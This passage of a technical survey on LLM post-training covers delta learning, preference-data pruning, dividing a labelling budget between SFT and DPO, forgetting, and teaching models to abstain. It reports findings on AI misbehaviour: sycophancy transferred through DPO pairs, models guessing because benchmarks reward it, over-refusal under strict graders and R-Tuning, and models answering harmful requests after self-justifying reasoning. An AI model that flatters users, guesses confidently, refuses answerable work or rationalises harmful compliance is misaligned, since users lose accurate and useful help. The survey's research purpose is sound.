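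They also give a proof for a much simpler model, a linear classifier. Treat each classifier as a vector, and let $\theta^*$ be the perfect one. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the cosine $\alpha$ of its angle to $\theta^*$. Suppose a better teacher has $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and a worse one $\alpha_r = 0.1$, which makes them right 60% and 53% of the time. The student has $\alpha_0 = 0.6$ and is right 70% of the time, so copying either teacher would hurt it. But if $\hat\theta_c$ and $\hat\theta_r$ are the teachers' vectors scaled to length 1, then

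$$\langle \theta^*,\, \hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r\rangle=\alpha_c-\alpha_r=0.2$$

The difference between the teachers points partly towards the perfect classifier, however weak they both are. The rest of the difference is error, and it matters only if it lines up with the student's own errors. If $s$ measures that overlap, the student can improve when

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0 s>0$$

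With these numbers, $s$ must stay below 0.21. In a space with many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so $s$ is usually close to zero. Training has to stop early enough, though, because long training also fits the student to the teachers' errors. A language model is far more complicated than this, so the proof explains how delta learning can work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

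### Olmo 3's pairs and what else they taught

The institute adopted this method for Olmo 3 after more SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3-32B made Olmo 3 Think worse. The same kind of text helped when it was used as the chosen response in a pair, with a rejected response from Qwen3-0.6B. For the 7B Think model, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, but IFEval fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The institute filtered only the chosen responses, since an error in a rejected response can make the contrast more useful.

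The first attempt at GPT-judged pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct used a better judge and newer models than for Olmo 2, but it brought no gains and even did harm. One possible reason, based on delta learning, is that newer models produce fewer bad responses to reject. The final version used 23 models of widely varying ability. The institute also had to counteract a bias towards long answers, a common side effect of preference data. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers small models for phones and laptops, describes a similar concern with length. Its recipe consists of SFT, length-normalised preference optimisation, and finally merging several trained models into one. Length normalisation generally means scoring a response per token so that length alone doesn't affect the comparison.

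Two teachers can differ consistently in habits as well as skills. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Olmo 3 7B did so 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The DPO pairs contain no clear examples of this behaviour, and only 4% are multi-turn conversations. But Qwen3-32B, the source of the chosen responses, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, which dropped to 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

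Cleaning did not solve this. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method flagged as most responsible for the increase had little effect, and 75,000 random delta-learning pairs were enough to produce all of it. Drawing the responses from a large pool of models worked better, making the effect much weaker. The researchers tested only 7B and 8B models on factual multiple-choice questions, but reversing the labels is a very direct test of the cause.

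### Pruning public preference datasets

Many developers start from public preference data instead of making their own. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five such datasets by training eight models on each. They then scored every response with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, it gave the higher score to the response labeled as rejected in 20% to 30% of pairs.

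This suggests that many of these pairs teach the model little or push it in a doubtful direction. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another about as often, and a reward model makes mistakes too.

Djuhera and colleagues built a new set, UltraMix, from all five. Their first version kept pairs whose prompts were well written and not trivially easy, and whose chosen response the reward model scored above both the rejected response and a minimum threshold. They also removed duplicates. Models trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs barely beat those trained on TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets, and did worse at programming and following precise instructions. As with Llama 3's code filter, strict selection had changed the mixture of tasks. The researchers added back 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 information-seeking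 and reasoning pairs with prompts of only average quality.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| UltraMix, 170,000 pairs | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| UltraMix, 187,000 pairs | 55.4 | 61.6 |
| UltraMix, 190,000 pairs | 56.0 | 62.1 |

These are averages over 14 benchmarks. The final set is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beat it on all eight models. Some of the gain may come from combining five sources, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pruning.

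Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, tested pruning a single dataset, UltraFeedback, by how much each pair helps a particular model. They started with an influence function, which checks whether training on one pair would change the parameters in the same direction as training on a set of held-out pairs. The middle third of pairs by influence worked best. The pairs with the highest influence, which they had expected to be best, made the model overfit to a few comparisons, and those with the lowest made it worse at telling good responses from bad.

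Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Two other scores, which took five minutes, gave a similar selection. One is the gap between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. The other is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and under a copy trained on the held-out pairs. The researchers kept pairs in the middle range of both scores. The table shows how often an LLM judge preferred the resulting Llama 3.1 8B to its SFT version on two sets of prompts.

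| Pairs used for DPO | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6% | 78.4% |
| Random 64% | 74.8% | 75.9% |
| 64% selected by GPT-4 scores | 80.6% | 81.1% |
| 64% selected by a reward model | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 64% in the middle range of both new scores | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Only the pairs that the new scores rejected | 64.3% | 61.2% |

The random subset shows that a smaller dataset is not inherently better. Training on the rejected pairs alone still improved on the SFT model, but adding them to the other pairs made the result worse.

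Zhang and colleagues conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. The selections overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families. Pairs selected by GPT-4 scores helped Llama but lowered Qwen3 8B's win rate on one small benchmark from 62% to 52%. The overlap is weak evidence, because scores computed from a model will differ between models even if the value of a pair does not. But the conclusion fits the delta learning results, in which responses from the same teacher could be too weak for one purpose and too strong for another. It also means a public dataset cleaned for one model may need different pruning for another.

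## Dividing a labelling budget between demonstrations and preference pairs

Meta and the Allen Institute for AI could afford plenty of both demonstrations and preference pairs. A team improving one skill on a small budget has to decide how many of each to buy. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied this choice at Georgia Tech with more than 1,000 training runs.

The experiments covered four skills: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Each run started with a pretrained model, mainly Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, and a budget of 100 to 20,000 examples. SFT came first and used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the budget, and DPO used the rest. With 10,000 examples and a 25% share for SFT, the model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 pairs. No prompt appeared in both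 stages, because sharing prompts had given worse results in early experiments.

SFT alone worked best below about 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference data worked better. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with 25% SFT data did as well as 20,000 with 75%. The pattern was similar with KTO, another method that trains on a fixed set of preference data. The benefit of mixing varied by skill, and in mathematics even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

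### The cold-start problem

Without any demonstrations, applying DPO to preference pairs brought the smaller pretrained models little or no improvement on any task. The 8B model got better at summarising and following instructions given enough pairs, but improved only modestly in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first largely fixed it, and raised results on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems, by 15% to 20%.

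One of their sample problems shows the difference. A pair of boots costs $5 more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The last column of the table gives the average length of responses to 50 random GSM8K problems. The training responses averaged 457 characters.

| Training | Response to the boots problem | Average length in characters |
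|---|---|---|
| None | A single sentence saying $200 | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Numbered steps, but subtracts the $5 and gets $94 | 426 |
| 10,000 pairs | Numbered lines that repeat the same meaningless sum | 568 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Numbered steps ending in $104 | 446 |

The researchers also read the responses to those 50 problems. The pretrained model often replied with a word or phrase, even though its instructions were to write numbered steps in a particular format. DPO alone produced some multi-step reasoning but didn't teach the model the format.

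Much of this follows from how DPO works. The pretrained model, which serves as the reference here, hardly ever writes solutions in the required format, and DPO can make a chosen solution more likely relative to a rejected one while both remain rare. A few hundred demonstrations can teach the format, and the preference pairs can then teach the model which of two well-formatted solutions is better. In line with this explanation, a weaker penalty for drifting from the reference model (a lower β) slightly improved mathematics performance when DPO started from the pretrained model.

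The source of the pairs may also have contributed. Raghavendra and colleagues generated the responses in the mathematics pairs with a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint already trained on 1,000 demonstrations. The pairs therefore resembled what a model writes after SFT, and were further off-policy for a model without it. The runs with "no demonstrations" also depended on those 1,000 demonstrations, which the budget didn't count.

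### Working out the cost

So far the budget has been a number of examples, which treats a demonstration and a preference label as equally expensive. When Raghavendra and colleagues made their mathematics data with GPT-4o in early 2025, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference label $0.0011. At these prices, the two datasets that performed equally well cost:

- 5,000 examples, 25% SFT: 1,250 × $0.0023 + 3,750 × $0.0011 = $7.00
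- 20,000 examples, 75% SFT: 15,000 × $0.0023 + 5,000 × $0.0011 = $40.00

The larger dataset has four times as many examples but costs almost six times as much, because a larger share of them are demonstrations. The next table shows the same calculation for the other price ratios the researchers simulated.

| Price of a demonstration | Price of a preference label | 5,000 examples, 25% SFT | 20,000 examples, 75% SFT |
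|---|---|---|---|
| $0.010 | $0.001 | $16.25 | $155.00 |
| $0.005 | $0.001 | $10.00 | $80.00 |
| $0.0023 | $0.0011 | $7.00 | $40.00 |
| $0.001 | $0.001 | $5.00 | $20.00 |
| $0.001 | $0.005 | $20.00 | $40.00 |

The smaller dataset is cheaper in every row, but its advantage shrinks as preference labels become more expensive. Raghavendra and colleagues found that spending heavily on demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or a demonstration cost much less than a preference label.

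A developer usually starts with a sum of money. At GPT-4o's prices, $1 buys at most 909 examples of any kind, so the results support spending all of it on about 430 demonstrations. With $20, spending 25% on SFT buys about 2,170 demonstrations and leaves enough for 13,640 preference pairs, while spending 10% buys about 870 demonstrations and leaves enough for 16,360 pairs. Either split provides enough demonstrations to avoid a cold start.

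For a dataset of 10,000 examples, human labels cost far more than training. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a preference label, so the two cost about the same. Interconnects estimates $5 to $20 per label, about ten times as much. Training on that many examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75.

### How much the exact split matters

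Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, extended the study to models of up to 14 billion parameters. Besides DPO, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. They looked for the splits that came close to the best one, rather than for the single best split.

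On most tasks, the splits that kept at least 90% of the best score covered 55% to 75% of the range between no SFT and all SFT. This is a loose standard, since if the best model scores 60%, a model that scores 54% passes. In some cases the range was wide because no split helped much. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored about 2.0 on helpfulness before training and only about 2.3 after it.

Below 5,000 examples, the results were noisy and the ranking of the splits kept changing, so Wang and colleagues left these budgets out of their main analysis. The 1,000-example threshold from the first study is therefore a rough guide at best. The cold-start result looks firmer. DPO without SFT was consistently worse than the other splits, so Wang and colleagues excluded it when they varied prices.

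One suggested way to choose a split with little compute is to try five splits at the full budget on the smallest model in the family, then use the midpoint of those that come within 5% or 10% of the best score. In tests on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the chosen split also met the same threshold on the larger model in 94.3% of cases at 5% and 97.1% at 10%.

Returns on preference data also diminish. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) proposes that the gain from post-training grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is how far the language model may drift from its starting point. If drift isn't the limiting factor, using 10,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 increases the gain by about 15%, because $\sqrt{4/3}$ is about 1.15. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 adds about another 12%.

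Both budget studies trained models on one skill at a time, with data much like the test questions. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's parameters and trains small added matrices, and the best split might differ under full training. The Georgia Tech study used only offline methods and models below 10 billion parameters. In a full pipeline, data for one skill can lower scores on another, as the Olmo 3 mixing experiments showed, and single-skill studies can't measure this effect.

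### Adding both kinds of data to a full pipeline

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to that situation. Its aim was to make a model answer questions in line with a framework drawn from Islamic ethics, theology and law. Over about a year, seven scholars looked for prompts on which existing models gave unacceptable answers. They wrote, edited or approved 2,782 better answers to use as demonstrations, and made 5,386 preference pairs by matching acceptable answers with rejected ones.

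The researchers mixed this data into a pipeline that already had about 2.9 million demonstrations and 190,000 preference pairs for training a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They trained a baseline without the new data, a second model with the new demonstrations, and a third with both the new demonstrations and the new pairs. All three went through both SFT and DPO on the general data. Three of the scholars then compared the models' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

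| Comparison (A against B) | A better | B better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline against new demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline against new demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| New demonstrations against new demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The new demonstrations made up less than a thousandth of the SFT data, but they clearly changed the model. The pairs added little, and the difference in the last row isn't statistically significant (p = 0.166). For some prompts, the pairs may have caused failures that the model with only the new demonstrations avoided.

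This seems to contradict the Georgia Tech result, but the experiment is better evidence about reusing the same material in both stages than about buying new preference data. All of the prompts in the pairs also appeared among the demonstrations, and an expert wrote the chosen answer in 91% of pairs, so the model had probably already imitated many of these answers. Raghavendra and colleagues had avoided such overlap because it gave worse results. The rejected answers came from several models and may have contained mistakes that the trained model wouldn't make.

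There is reason for some caution about even the large effect of the demonstrations. The three judges had led the teams that wrote the data, and they often disagreed about individual prompts. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 overall and 0.04 for the last comparison. Answers from the model trained on the new demonstrations averaged 340 words, against 152 for the baseline, and longer answers won more often. Under the framework, answers should include context and explanation, so some of the extra length was intended.

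### Forgetting other skills

Training that improves one skill can make a model worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with RL by training models on one task and testing them on others, including mathematics and safety. The SFT demonstrations came from Llama 3.3 70B, and RL used GRPO with automatically checked answers. The table gives the changes in percentage points, where MMLU is a test of general knowledge and Countdown is an arithmetic game.

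| Model and training task | SFT, same task | SFT, other tasks | RL, same task | RL, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | +24.2 | −5.6 | +17.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4 | −14.6 | +8.4 | −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4 | −29.2 | +29.2 | +0.3 |

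SFT improved instruction following more than RL did, but it also degraded other skills much more. A lower learning rate reduced both the forgetting and the improvement in instruction following. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports negligible loss of instruction following after RL in models already trained to reason.

Chen and colleagues traced the difference to on-policy data. Removing the penalty for drift changed little in most of their tests, and a simpler RL algorithm forgot about as little as GRPO. SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting. Demonstrations can therefore cause less forgetting if the model keeps writing its own,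 at least for tasks where a program can check them.

These results don't show that DPO protects other skills in the same way, since a fixed set of pairs is on-policy only at the start of training, if at all. A team that buys preference pairs instead of demonstrations may not get RL's resistance to forgetting.

### Generalising to new problems

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found some support for the common view that SFT memorises while RL generalises. They studied more than 100 models trained on questions about DNA, RNA and proteins. In one DNA experiment, accuracy on familiar kinds of problem rose from about 68% after one pass of SFT to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar biological pathways, accuracy peaked at about 73% after two to four passes, then fell to 68% by the 32nd. RL after SFT raised accuracy on unfamiliar DNA problems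 by about five points. With a fixed budget, brief SFT followed by more RL gave the best balance, similar to the preference-heavy splits in the Georgia Tech study.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT can generalise well under the right conditions. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass, the model was better at mathematics but had gained little in some other subjects and was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 on a coding test, from 44.1 to 63.3 on a science test and from 64.2 to 68.9 on IFEval, which tests instruction following. When they instead used short, human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, the coding score fell to 20.4. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or nothing even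 from the long, checked solutions.

SFT beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests in a comparison that used the same starting model, problems and number of updates, but not the same amount of computing power. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also reports that ordinary SFT with suitable data can match or beat RL. However, after SFT on long solutions, the models in Ren and colleagues' study became more likely to answer harmful requests, often after producing reasoning that justified answering.

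The two studies' results also conflict on whether to buy more demonstrations or reuse existing ones. With the number of updates held constant, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes over 2,500 solutions than from one pass over 20,000 (59.9 versus 46.8 on science). In the biology study, adding data was more reliable than adding passes. Long mathematical solutions may take more repetition to learn. The Georgia Tech study used only two passes, so it may understate what SFT can do with such solutions.

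RL has limits too. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) concludes that RL after SFT mainly restores abilities that SFT damaged and creates few new ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites research in which RL made tasks interfere with one another or narrowed the range of a model's behaviour. The choice between SFT and RL therefore depends on the quality of the demonstrations, the length of training and what the model could already do.

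### Why the two stages might need different data

Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (ICML 2026) offer a mathematical explanation in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*. In their simplified setting, a model sees examples of a linear rule and estimates the rule's weights over several steps. SFT gives it the right estimate at each step, while their stand-in for RL corrects only the final estimate.

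Pretraining covers some directions in the input space well and others poorly. Suppose the variance in one direction was $\sigma_0$ during pretraining, and the new task adds $\delta$. Before post-training, each step multiplies the size of the remaining error by about $\delta/\sigma_0$, so after $k$ steps

$$|e_k| \approx \left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0}\right)^{k}|e_0|$$

where $e_0$ is the initial error. If $\sigma_0 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, three steps reduce the error to an eighth, and training on the final estimate can refine it further. If $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, three steps multiply the error by 1,000, and training becomes unstable unless the updates are tiny. SFT avoids this because it corrects each step separately. This resembles the cold-start problem, in that training on outcomes works best once the model can partly do the task.

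The theory also predicts that SFT benefits most from a small number of examples that the pretrained model finds hard. Additional examples can interfere with what the model learned in pretraining. RL needs more data, but the tasks shouldn't be too difficult. In tests on a GPT-2 model with 9.5 million parameters, more SFT data first reduced the error and then increased it, while more data for the RL stand-in kept reducing it.

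The theory's stand-in for a language model leaves out sampling and preference pairs, so we can't use the theory to decide how to divide a budget between SFT and DPO. We also can't use it to work out how many demonstrations would be too many for a real language model. Ren and colleagues got better results with 20,000 mathematical solutions than with 2,500, even when they kept both the number of passes and the number of updates the same.

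## Teaching a model to say that it does not know

For some behaviours, whether a demonstration is good depends on the model being trained, though the budget studies treat a good demonstration as good for any model. Whether a model should answer a factual question or say "I don't know" depends on which facts it has already learned, and the person writing the demonstration usually can't tell which facts those are. A model that answers regardless will sometimes hallucinate, meaning it will produce a plausible but false statement.

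### Schulman's argument

In a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the InstructGPT paper, used this problem to argue for reinforcement learning. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarised the lecture, and Yoav Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restated the argument at greater length.

Schulman starts from the idea that a pretrained model stores facts from its training text in something like a graph, and that SFT teaches it how to use them. Suppose a demonstration pairs a question about the genre of *Star Wars* with the answer "sci-fi". Almost any model has stored this fact, so it learns to answer from what it has stored. Another demonstration pairs a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film with the answer *Solo*. If that fact isn't in the pretraining text, the model has no basis for the answer,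 and training pushes it to give a title anyway. Even though the answer in the demonstration is correct, the model can learn from it to make up answers to other questions.

The opposite mistake is to demonstrate "I don't know" on a question the model could have answered, which teaches it to withhold information. Labellers can't avoid either mistake because they don't know which facts a particular model has learned. The same problem arises when another model writes the demonstrations. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would hallucinate more, and Goldberg adds that they may also copy ChatGPT's "I don't know" answers on questions they could have answered.

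Schulman concluded that demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt or challenge a false premise, but not when to do so. In RL, made-up answers are usually wrong and score badly, so the model should gradually learn to answer when it has the fact and to abstain otherwise.

Each step is open to objections. Readers of Goldberg's post pointed out that SFT usually changes parameters throughout the network, so training on the *Solo* example might add the missing fact. Goldberg accepts that a model may memorise a single answer, and sees no harm in it. But developers want models to generalise from their training, and he thinks a model trained on facts it doesn't know will learn to guess. The claim that nobody can tell what a model knows is also too strong, because developers can ask it the same question many times and check the answers.

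The case for RL has gaps too. A model that never says "I don't know" can't be rewarded for saying it, so Goldberg suggests teaching the phrase with demonstrations first. The model might then use it too often. Schulman also pointed out a weakness in OpenAI's reward model, which learned from rankings that don't record how much better one answer is than another. Labellers who can't check every claim also tend to prefer answers that sound convincing.

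One reader objected that in OpenAI's own tests, InstructGPT hallucinated less after SFT than after RL. Another replied that this held only for the largest model. The measure also covered tasks such as summarising, where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, while Schulman's argument is about answering from memory. TruthfulQA is closer to answering from memory, and the largest model did better on it after RL.

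### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the first half of the argument on PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they put each question into ten prompts with different worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question. They sorted the questions into four categories, then fine-tuned the model on equally large sets from each.

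| Category | Most likely answers before training | Share of questions | Test accuracy, training stopped early | Test accuracy, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Never right, but some random samples are | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | Never right, and neither are the samples | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

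Long training on unknown facts made the model give wrong answers to questions it had always answered correctly. Its accuracy on these "highly known" test questions was 95.6% when training stopped early, but 55.8% after 50 passes. The best training set contained facts that the model only sometimes got right, so keeping only the facts it always gets right isn't the best policy either.

When the training set mixed known and unknown facts, the harm from the unknown ones depended on how long training lasted. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. After the 5 to 10 passes through the data that gave the best results, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones beforehand made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the unknown examples were clearly harmful. In a regression across all the runs, learning known examples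 equal to a tenth of the training set was associated with a gain of about 0.7 points in test accuracy, while learning the same number of unknown examples was associated with a loss of about 0.8 points.

The harm spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training set. For example, teaching the model locations it did not know could make it worse at naming the founders of organisations. The model may have picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites another possible mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. Both mechanisms may contribute.

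Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know", in a set where half the questions were unknown. With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. After 50 passes through the training data, accuracy on the questions it answered was the same. Demonstrations can therefore teach a model to abstain, at least on short questions and in the one model they tested, if someone first measures which questions it can already answer correctly.

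### Probing before writing demonstrations

Meta built this kind of measurement into post-training. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, post-training was meant to teach the model to "know what it knows" rather than to add knowledge. The researchers took a passage from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about it. They then sampled several answers from the model, checked them against the passage and had Llama 3 rate how informative they were. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal, which was used as the demonstration.

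The procedure targets confident errors, so a vague answer doesn't lead to a refusal. Because the questions come from pretraining text, the procedure can also find facts that the model has seen but can't recall reliably. But pretraining text contains errors, and a correct answer that contradicts a faulty passage would count as wrong. The labels can also go out of date as training continues, because they describe the model at the time of the probe.

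### Preference pairs for long answers

A long answer often mixes true and false claims, so a choice between answering and abstaining is too coarse. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used DPO to train models to make fewer false claims. They had Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions. GPT-3.5 then split every response into separate claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".

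The researchers scored the claims in two ways. The first used a smaller model to check each claim against Wikipedia, and a response's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The second needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the share of answers that matched the most common one served as a measure of confidence. This method can give a false claim a high score if Llama 1 consistently gives a different answer to the question.

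In each pair of responses to the same prompt, the higher-scoring one became the chosen response, unless they tied. Ten responses per prompt make 45 pairs, so the biographies yielded up to 13,320 pairs and the medical answers up to 13,500. An earlier project had paid about $2,000 to have people check 505 biographies. At that rate, checking these 2,960 biographies would have cost nearly $12,000.

The resulting 7B model's factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's RLHF model, on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Training with the Wikipedia scores led the model to make more true claims and fewer false ones than it did after SFT. Training with the confidence scores did not quite improve both.

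Pairs like these can also favor shorter answers, because leaving out a doubtful claim raises the share of true ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that the more factual responses in its data tended to be shorter, and that DPO training therefore produced much shorter answers. The increase in true claims from Tian and colleagues' Wikipedia-scored model suggests that it did more than shorten its answers.

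### How a reward sets the threshold for answering

An RL reward can specify how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p-c(1-p)$$

which is greater than 0 only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% for $c=1$, 75% for $c=3$ and 90% for $c=9$. With $c=3$, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

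With no penalty for errors, the confidence threshold for answering is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most benchmarks work this way and so reward guessing. A random guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which still beats abstaining on a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero otherwise. If a wrong answer lost 3 points ($c=3$), the same guess would lose about 3 points on average. Without a penalty, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains, so developers who tune models for such scores encourage guessing.

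Of ten widely used evaluations that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but may still have scored it below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the threshold and the penalty in the question, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. For a threshold $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$. (Their paper gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

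Their proposal is about tests, but the same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. The argument for RL therefore lacks a condition, since made-up answers score worse than abstentions only if the reward distinguishes between them.

### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards compared

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on the same models. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory. The last two rows show models trained with GRPO, with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

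| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0.0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" on unknown questions | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| RL, −1 for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| RL, 0 for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Consistent with Schulman's argument, SFT on correct answers made the model answer everything and increased its errors. When the RL reward scored abstaining the same as a wrong answer, the model also stopped abstaining and made more errors than before training. Changing only the score for abstaining cut errors by about two thirds.

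The third row is R-Tuning, which is similar to Gekhman and colleagues' relabelling. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and used "I don't know" as the demonstration if none was right. The resulting model abstained about as often as the one in the last row but gave far fewer right answers. It also abstained far too often elsewhere. On GSM8K, the school maths test, it declined 91.3% of problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83.0% solved by the original model. After RL with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model solved 84.6% and declined only 2.7%.

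Training on preference pairs alone reduced wrong answers only slightly. In tests where the models also received search results, the share of wrong answers was 54.1% without training, 51.1% after DPO and 48.8% after R-Tuning. It was 18.8% after RL that gave a reward of 0 for abstaining. Making new pairs from the current model after each round of DPO lowered the share to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. The initial drop fits the earlier evidence that on-policy data helps, though repeated DPO was unstable here.

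The results in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) look much better for DPO. With the same legal data and training budget, Ministral-8B identified the better of two responses in 72.7% of pairs after DPO and 60.3% after SFT on one test, and in 91.7% after DPO and 58.3% after SFT on another. But these tests measure how well the model ranks existing responses, which is close to what DPO trains directly. They don't establish that the model would abstain at the right time when writing its own responses.

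The results of RL depended heavily on the grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced their LLM judge with a simple rule-based check, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. This is probably because such a check marks correct answers as wrong if the wording differs, so answering is rarely worth the risk of a penalty. When wrong answers are penalized, a grader that rejects correct ones can teach a model to stop answering, though post-training on other tasks may tolerate a good deal of error in the rewards.

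Rewarding a model for mathematics and instruction following may also affect how it treats questions that have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that SFT and DPO improved Tülu's abstention in most scenarios, but that reasoning models abstained less well than the non-reasoning models they were compared with, even on mathematics. One reasoning model filled in the missing information in an unanswerable problem and solved it instead of abstaining.

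### Leaving the decision outside the model

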